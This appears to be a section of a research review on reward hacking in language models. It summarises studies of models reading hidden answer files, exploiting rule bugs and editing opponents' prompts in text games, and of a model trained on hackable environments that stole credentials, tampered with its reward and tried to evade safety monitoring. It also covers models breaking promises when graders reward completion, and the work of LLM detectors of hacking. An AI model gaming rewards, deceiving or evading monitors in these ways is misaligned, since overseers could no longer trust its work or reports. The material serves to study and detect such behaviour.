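Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted several kinds of exploit in 21 games from TextArena, an open collection of text games such as Wordle, Sudoku and Battleship. They surrounded each game with a simulated file system. Besides making moves, a model could list folders and read or write files, as a programming assistant can. For every planted hack $h$, the software evaluates

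$$h(\text{obs}, a) \in \{0, 1\},$$

which is 1 only when action $a$, taken after observation obs, triggers that hack. No person or language model has to interpret what happened.

The researchers tested twelve finished models without training them further. Each model played every game in five series of three plays, and a series counted as hacked if the model triggered a hack at least once during it.

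| Planted hack | What the software counts | Average rate | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden solution | Reading a file that contains the answer | 12.7% | 0% (three models), 56.3% (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
| Bug in the rules | Making a move that only the faulty code allows | 34.8% | 8% (Gemini 3.1 Pro), 50% (Qwen3.6 Plus) |
| Opponent's prompt, reading | Opening a file with the opponent's instructions | 17.5% | 0% (five models), 60% (GLM-5.1) |
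| Opponent's prompt, editing | Adding text to what the opponent sees | 3.8% | 0% (seven models), 31.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

Averaged over the four kinds of hack, the rates ranged from 8.5 percent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 9.5 percent. The rates differed widely between kinds. Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited bugs least often but edited its opponent's prompt far more often than any other model, so a low rate on one kind of hack is weak evidence of a low rate on the others.

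The samples are also small. Only five games contained a bug, which gives 25 series per model. The gap between GPT-5.4's 28 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6's 36 percent is two series.

Roth and colleagues then varied the conditions for five of the models. Harder versions of Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle generally led to more hacking. This matches the programming task, where an exploit helps a model most on problems it can't solve. Explicitly banning hacking lowered the rate for every model but didn't eliminate it. Threatening to replace a model if it lost made little difference, though Claude and Gemini hacked less.

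The researchers also compare the models' ability by reporting how often each model won the games in which it did not hack. This win rate may overstate the ability of a model that hacks mainly when a game is going badly, because the games that remain are its easier ones.

Some of the counted actions may not have been cheating. The Wordle prompt in the main comparison gave the rules but did not forbid reading other files, and a model may open a file just to explore. In the Tower of Hanoi, a model that plays poorly may trigger the planted bug by putting a large disk on a small one by mistake.

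Roth and colleagues reply that some models acknowledged the rules in their written reasoning before breaking them, and that a model that hacked once almost always did so again. The repetition is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models remembered earlier games in the series and so already knew where the answer was after one discovery. Written reasoning can also be ambiguous. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding that 72 percent of hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, which often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

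### Does the habit spread?

A model that learns to replace one test function may have learned only that trick, or it may have learned to pursue high scores by any available means. Anthropic reported evidence of wider effects in 2025. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, researchers gave a pretrained model hints about manipulating rewards and trained it in real programming environments. Models that learned to exploit the reward could also start to deceive and sabotage.

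A larger Anthropic experiment followed in August 2026. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 environments they knew were hackable. The environments came from Anthropic's own production training, and the researchers had not planted the flaws. This makes the experiment a better guide to natural flaws than one with a loophole designed for the purpose. However, selecting only hackable environments made hacking far more rewarding than it would normally be.

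The researchers then tested the model, which they call Hacker-Opus, in simulations. One was based on the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Hacker-Opus stole credentials and attacked simulated outside systems to get the answer key, in one case after describing the target as real. In other tests it tampered with its own reward and tried to get around safety monitoring. The checkpoint it was trained from never made an unauthorised attack.

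Hacker-Opus appeared aligned when a test had no visible grader and no harmful action that would earn a reward. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the model refused an ordinary user's request for help with a terrorist plot, but the researchers could get it to comply by telling it that its answer would be graded.

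This pattern differs from the one found in earlier work by Owain Evans and others, in which a model trained to write insecure code began to give harmful advice on unrelated subjects. In Hacker-Opus, the habit spread from some graded tasks to others. That range is still wide, and this pattern makes the problem hard to notice. One of the researchers remarked that ordinary alignment tests gave little sign of it.

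Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training is a plausible contributor to the recent incidents. But comparing Hacker-Opus with its starting checkpoint can't separate the effect of the flaws from that of extensive additional reinforcement learning. Comparing it with a model trained for as long on repaired versions of the same environments would help separate the two. *Shallow Beliefs* used a repaired environment for this purpose, on a much smaller scale. It also found that first training a model on about 56,000 invented documents that present hacking as compatible with good behaviour did not prevent the damage from spreading.

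*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between Apollo Research and OpenAI, tests for reward-seeking directly by measuring how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes a grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that seeks the grader's approval and one that follows its developers' intentions behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

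The researchers therefore created disagreement. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. For one copy, the documents said that the grader rewards a certain feature $f$ and the developer prefers its opposite; for the other copy, the roles were reversed. The measure is the difference in how often the copies produce the feature:

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader prefers } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{developer prefers } f).$$

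A model that ignores both parties has a gap of zero, and one that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 points. The features included harmless programming style choices, such as two equivalent ways of building a list.

On that choice of style, the open model gpt-oss-120b had an average gap of 33 points, while a version that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards had a gap of 86 points. The training had taught the model to exploit tests, but it now also followed the supposed grader on a question of style unrelated to exploits. The effect was much weaker in a second model, Kimi K2.5, which had also learned less of the hacking.

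The team also examined checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. In one task the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the job.

| Checkpoint | Promise broken if the grader rewards completion | Promise broken if the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

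The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87 percent of the time before it had seen any of the documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. The belief that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour, which suggests that its honesty depended on being rewarded. The figures don't describe the model that people used, because the released o3 went through further training.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account by the same researchers, stresses that reward-seeking and reward hacking do not imply each other. A model may skip difficult tests out of habit, without any thought of a grader. Another may reason about the grader constantly and still behave well because it expects good behaviour to earn the reward. The paper also treats reward-seeking as specific to a type of task, so a model could consider the grader when programming but not in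 conversation.

The type of reward may affect which behaviors spread to other tasks. According to Astral Codex Ten, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, distinguishes automated graders, which a model can hack outright, from graders that apply a looser rubric, which it can only flatter or game. Models may treat people as the second kind. If he is right, training on flawed tests would lead models to attack other tests, while training on human preferences would lead to subtler faults such as flattery. None of the experiments on flawed tests compared the two kinds of reward directly.

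### Hacking rates of released models

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which publicly compares released models on 17 benchmarks, including reward hacking. Gray Swan (2026) lists five models from OpenAI and Anthropic as having the lowest hacking rates, between 0.7 and 9.5 percent.

iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which relies on reporting by TechCrunch, gives individual results from 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate at 0.8 percent. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1 percent, Grok 4.7 scored 50.9 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8 percent. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the same figures.

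The lowest rate reported in the press differs slightly from the one in the announcement, which lists GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol but not GPT-6.2 Astra. The press and the announcement may describe different versions of the results. The gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent is far too large for this to matter, but small differences near the top of the ranking deserve little weight. Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a published conflict-of-interest policy, though it also carries out private evaluations for AI developers.

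Gemini's 62.8 percent and Qwen3-4B's 79 percent are not comparable measures of how prone the two models are to hacking. Qwen's rate was close to zero before hundreds of updates rewarded the small model for one particular exploit, so it shows how quickly a reward can teach a model to hack. Gemini's rate comes from Gray Swan, which tests what finished models do when they have an opportunity to hack. Developers may have trained those models against cheating, and someone else chose the test scenarios.

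The unit of counting differs as well. The programming study counted single answers, and Roth and colleagues counted series of three games. If a model has a 10 percent chance of hacking in each game and the games are independent, its rate per series is

$$1 - 0.9^3 \approx 27\%,$$

although its behaviour is the same. The choice of scenarios can matter even more, as the spread between Roth's four kinds of hack makes clear. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) uses yet another set, eight environments, to compare models such as o3, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. A model's rank would be more convincing if it held across several of these suites.

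A model that rarely hacks on a public benchmark may still have hacked in training. Developers may have removed the behaviour afterwards, or the model may recognise the scenario as a test and behave in the way it expects to be graded well. Højmark and colleagues recorded cases in which a model identified the experiment as a trap and chose the answer that would look aligned. Tests of released models are therefore poor evidence about whether a particular reward encourages hacking. Researchers can study that better by training one model with the loophole open and another with it closed.

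## How well can language models recognise reward hacking in a transcript?

A short program can detect when a model uses a planted loophole. But if nobody knows about the loophole, someone has to read the transcript, which records the task and everything the model wrote and did, and decide whether the model cheated. Held-out metrics like GRUE's can show that quality fell over a training run, but they seldom identify the outputs responsible. There are usually too many transcripts for people to read, so developers can use another language model to judge them.

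*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models recognise reward hacking in finished transcripts. Its results therefore don't depend on how a policy adapts to a monitor during training, unlike those of Wong and colleagues.

### Six kinds of hacking

RH-Detect converts eleven public datasets (92,761 rows in total) to one format. Each row has a prompt, one or more responses, a label and a category. The counts in the table are for the main test and include clean responses to similar tasks.

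| Category | Example | Transcripts in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Output style gaming | A recommendation letter earns points for positive words, so the model piles on superlatives | 2,261 |
| Evaluation gaming | A program has to sort documents into groups, and the model writes in the expected answers for the test documents | 1,976 |
| Deception | A model playing Wordle reads the answer from a file, then invents plausible earlier guesses | 407 |
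| Reward tampering | The model replaces the function that checks its answer with one that always approves | 334 |
| Environment exploitation | Tests run out of time, and the model changes the time limit instead of fixing the code | 43 |
| Sycophancy | The model picks the answer that matches the user's stated opinion, whether or not it is true | 0 |

The main test used six datasets of free-form responses. Sycophancy appears only in the multiple-choice data, so the main results don't cover it. The test had 5,021 units, each a prompt with one response, and about half were hacks. Quan and colleagues left out transcripts longer than 32,000 tokens, which removed 153 units, all from one dataset of long agent runs.

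Six off-the-shelf models received the same instruction, which described reward hacking as pursuing a metric in ways that conflict with the intended task and gave examples such as tampering with tests. The models had to give a probability from 0 to 100 that the user would want the transcript flagged, and a score of 50 or more counted as a flag. The input did not include the label or the name of the dataset. It also didn't show who wrote each message, because the software joined the messages without speaker names.

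### Scoring a detector with AUROC

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the same measure as the AUC that Sifa and colleagues reported for their reward model. Here it measures the chance that a randomly chosen hack scores higher than a randomly chosen clean transcript, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose a detector scores three hacks at 90, 70 and 40, and two clean transcripts at 50 and 10. The hack scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a hack and a clean transcript, so the AUROC is 0.83. Halving every score would leave the AUROC unchanged, but no transcript would then reach a threshold of 50. A detector that ranks transcripts well can therefore still miss every hack at a particular threshold.

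The table shows both the AUROC over all transcripts together and the average of the AUROCs for each dataset. The false-positive rate is the share of clean transcripts that the detector flags. The last two columns compare MALT and TRACE, in which a model uses tools over many turns, with the other four datasets.

| Detector | AUROC, pooled | AUROC, average | False-positive rate | Accuracy, other four | Accuracy, MALT and TRACE |
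|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 0.943 | 3.5% | 96.1% | 80.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 0.951 | 2.2% | 95.9% | 82.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.960 | 0.938 | 9.4% | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 0.933 | 6.4% | 91.9% | 81.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 0.891 | 6.2% | 88.3% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 0.857 | 35.3% | 73.6% | 83.0% |

Grok became unavailable before the researchers finished, so its figures leave out MALT. Most of the six models are small and inexpensive (testing one cost less than $5), so larger models might do better.

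Pooled AUROC includes pairs in which the hack comes from one dataset and the clean transcript from another. A detector can rank such pairs correctly because one dataset's hacks are blatant or another's clean responses are plainly harmless. Averaging the AUROCs of the individual datasets avoids this and puts Gemini slightly ahead of Qwen.

### False alarms when hacking is rare

Half the transcripts in the test were hacks, which is far more than most developers would expect in ordinary use. Suppose that 1 percent of 10,000 outputs are hacks. Gemini had the lowest false-positive rate, and if that rate carried over, it would flag

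$$9{,}900 \times 0.022 \approx 218$$

clean outputs, compared with at most 100 real hacks. Its accuracy in the test implies that it caught about 89 percent of hacks, so the proportion of flags that are right would be

$$\frac{89}{89+218} \approx 0.29.$$

In the test itself, about 98 percent of Gemini's flags were right. Only the share of hacks differs between the two cases. Qwen, which had the best pooled AUROC, would raise about 347 false alarms, and GPT-5 Nano about 3,500.

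Gemini could still save a lot of work, because a person would have to read about 300 outputs instead of 10,000. Using its flags as an automatic penalty in training would be much riskier, since most of the penalised outputs would not contain a hack. The problem is worse for rarer hacks, such as the one in Wong and colleagues' programming task before training made it common.

### Which transcripts are hardest?

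The four strongest detectors that covered every dataset were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on MALT and TRACE than on the other four datasets, mostly because they missed more hacks. The share of hacks they caught fell by 25 to 28 points, and Gemini caught only about two thirds of the hacks in MALT and TRACE.

Quan and colleagues warn against attributing this to tool use, because MALT and TRACE also differ from the other datasets in source, length, task type, mix of categories, and how their creators obtained and checked the hacks. Because these differences occur together, the comparison can't show which one matters.

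Their other results suggest that most of the gap comes from TRACE. All 407 transcripts in the deception category are from MALT, and Qwen classified 90.9 percent of them correctly. Its average over both datasets was 80.2 percent, so it must have classified only about 72 percent of the remaining transcripts correctly, and nearly all of those are from TRACE. The same calculation gives about 75 percent for Gemini. Both datasets consist of long exchanges with tools, so that format alone does not explain the gap well, although the test left out MALT's longest transcripts.

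TRACE comes from *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026). Its creators generated coding sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. People checked the sessions, and subtlety was one of the quality requirements. Some of the simulated users trust the assistant too much and accept its work, which the creators acknowledge could mislead a detector. Removing the speaker names may have made this worse, because the detector could not easily tell a user's approval from the assistant's claims. According to Quan and colleagues, the TRACE study found that detectors do better when they can compare several transcripts at once.

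GPT-5 Nano, by contrast, was more accurate on MALT and TRACE than on the other datasets. It raised far fewer false alarms on those two but did not catch more hacks.

The four strongest detectors classified 98 to 100 percent of the reward-tampering transcripts correctly, but all of those transcripts come from Countdown-Code, an arithmetic game in which the model can edit the file that checks its answer. The detectors can recognise this exploit, but they might do worse on a less obvious form of tampering. Accuracy was lowest for environment exploitation, between 54 and 72 percent for the same detectors, but that category has only 43 transcripts.

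Most of the hacks in the test also came from models that had been prompted to hack. School of Reward Hacks and Jozdien's Realistic Reward Hacks, both made this way, supply nearly three quarters of the transcripts. Prompted hacks may be easier to recognise than those a model has learned in training.

### Does the model's reasoning help?

Many transcripts include the reasoning a model wrote before its answer. This reasoning might help a detector by revealing a plan to cheat, or mislead it by making the cheating sound legitimate. Quan and colleagues tested detectors on the same transcripts with the reasoning removed, and then on the reasoning alone.

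| Detector | Full transcript | Reasoning removed | Reasoning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.779 | 0.849 | 0.655 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.977 | 0.950 | 0.645 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.816 | 0.816 | 0.588 |

Removing the reasoning raised the AUROC of the small model Qwen3.5-4B but lowered that of Qwen 3.5 Flash. A stronger detector may be better at using the reasoning without being misled by its excuses, though the experiment didn't test this. Qwen3.5-4B was tested on nearly all the transcripts, while the other two models were tested on a sample of 800 that excluded MALT. Reasoning was also defined loosely. In tool-use transcripts it usually meant any text before the first tool call in a message, which could include an ordinary explanation to the user.

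In another test, a model first quoted the suspicious passages and then judged only those. Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 0.958 when it chose its own passages, but 0.879 when GPT-5 Nano chose them. Using a cheap model to select the evidence can therefore substantially lower a better detector's score.

Some hacks leave no sign in the written reasoning. To catch them, *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) proposes measuring how much reasoning effort the model needed, since a shortcut should take less effort than solving the task. The method detected exploits in mathematics and programming, both when the prompt contained a loophole and when the reward model had one.

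### Training a detector

Quan and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-4B to answer YES for a hack and NO for a clean transcript. The model's score for each transcript was the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO. To test whether the training transferred, they held out one dataset at a time, trained the model on the others, and tested it on the held-out dataset. The trained model's results are averages over three seeds.

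| Dataset left out | AUROC before training | AUROC after training |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown-Code | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Jozdien | 0.745 | 0.984 |
| Matonski | 0.977 | 0.982 |
| MALT | 0.881 | 0.937 |
| TRACE | 0.716 | 0.742 |
| School of Reward Hacks | 0.869 | 0.729 |
| Average | 0.859 | 0.895 |

Average AUROC rose by 0.036, but a developer could not have counted on that gain on a new dataset. AUROC fell by 0.140 on School of Reward Hacks and rose only slightly on TRACE, where there was the most room to improve. The trained detectors were also more confident in some of their mistakes. The results on MALT and TRACE are particularly limited because the software cut the middle out of inputs longer than 4,096 tokens, which may have removed the hack.

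Detectors trained on one format did not transfer to the other. Training on multiple-choice questions produced an AUROC of 0.999 on other multiple-choice questions but 0.492 on free-form responses, no better than guessing. Training on free-form responses produced 0.997 on new examples from the same datasets but lowered the AUROC on multiple-choice questions from 0.587 to 0.445. A developer who tests a detector only on data like its training data could badly overestimate how well it works.

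For the dataset where training had backfired, the researchers tried GRPO. The detector wrote its reasoning and then a probability $p$, and earned

$$r = 1 - (p-y)^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 for a hack and 0 for a clean transcript. An estimate of 90 percent earns 0.99 if the transcript is a hack and 0.19 if it is clean. AUROC on School of Reward Hacks rose from 0.862 to 0.879, so GRPO avoided the earlier drop. But this was a single run, the gain was not statistically significant, and about a third of the final responses still contained no usable probability.

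### When the label is wrong

A detector also loses points when it correctly classifies a mislabelled example. In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases while testing Jev, a commercial model that answers fixed questions with probabilities instead of text. They used 44 benchmarks covering ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. On the 31 benchmarks where they could ask and score a general yes-or-no question about the behaviour, the median AUROC was 0.886.

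Jev's AUROCs on the three of those benchmarks that covered reward hacking were 0.829, 0.870 and 1.000. Together, the three contain only 168 examples. One model with 2 billion parameters produced all of them, and Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled them. The figures therefore can't show whether Jev is better or worse than the detectors in RH-Detect.

Detectors may also need information about the task's intended goal. When Guo and colleagues added the intended goal and the flawed reward to the input on two of the reward-hacking benchmarks, AUROC rose by 0.098 on one and 0.035 on the other. With so few examples, neither gain was clearly different from zero.

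On a typical benchmark, Jev's average probability differed from the true failure rate by about 12 percentage points, so a threshold of 50 percent could flag far too few or too many cases. Guo and colleagues recommend using ten labelled examples to choose the threshold. This raised the median F1, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of failures caught, from 0.706 to 0.793, but it did not help on the benchmarks with validated labels.

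To find out why Jev and the labels disagreed, a reader classified 311 of the disputed examples. Jev was wrong in 25 percent, and the labelling rule was faulty in 29 percent. Nearly all of the faulty-rule cases came from one benchmark on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text a model is processing. In one example, the model was asked whether a text was hateful, but the text contained a hidden instruction to check for spam. The model followed the hidden instruction and answered "spam". The benchmark did not count this as a failure because the text was not spam, so the label depended on whether the model had done the attacker's task correctly. When Guo and colleagues relabelled the examples by whether the model had followed the hidden instruction, Jev's AUROC rose from 0.231 to 0.975.

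Excluding that benchmark and a set with human labels, Jev was wrong in 35 percent of the disputed examples. In many of the others, the judge's verdict was doubtful or people could reasonably disagree about what counts as a failure.

The reward-hacking labels had problems too. In a benchmark based on text adventures, the label depended on notes about the consequences of each choice, and Jev never saw the notes. In all three disagreements the reader checked in another benchmark, the judge's verdict contradicted the option the model had chosen.

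The audit had only one reader and could not reveal errors that Jev and the labels shared. Guo and colleagues had no human ratings for reward hacking, but human ratings gave a firmer check of Jev on another task, judging whether models had complied with harmful requests. Jev agreed with people on that task about as well as the benchmark's own scorer did. In the 116 cases where Jev and the scorer differed, people sided with Jev 49 percent of the time.

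Quan and colleagues do not report a similar audit of RH-Detect. A language model checked the labels in School of Reward Hacks, and the Jozdien labels were not checked. People reviewed the labels in MALT and TRACE, where the strongest detectors did worst, so careless labelling is less likely to explain the gap. If people read a sample of the disputed transcripts from each dataset, they could estimate how many of the apparent errors are detector mistakes rather than wrong labels.
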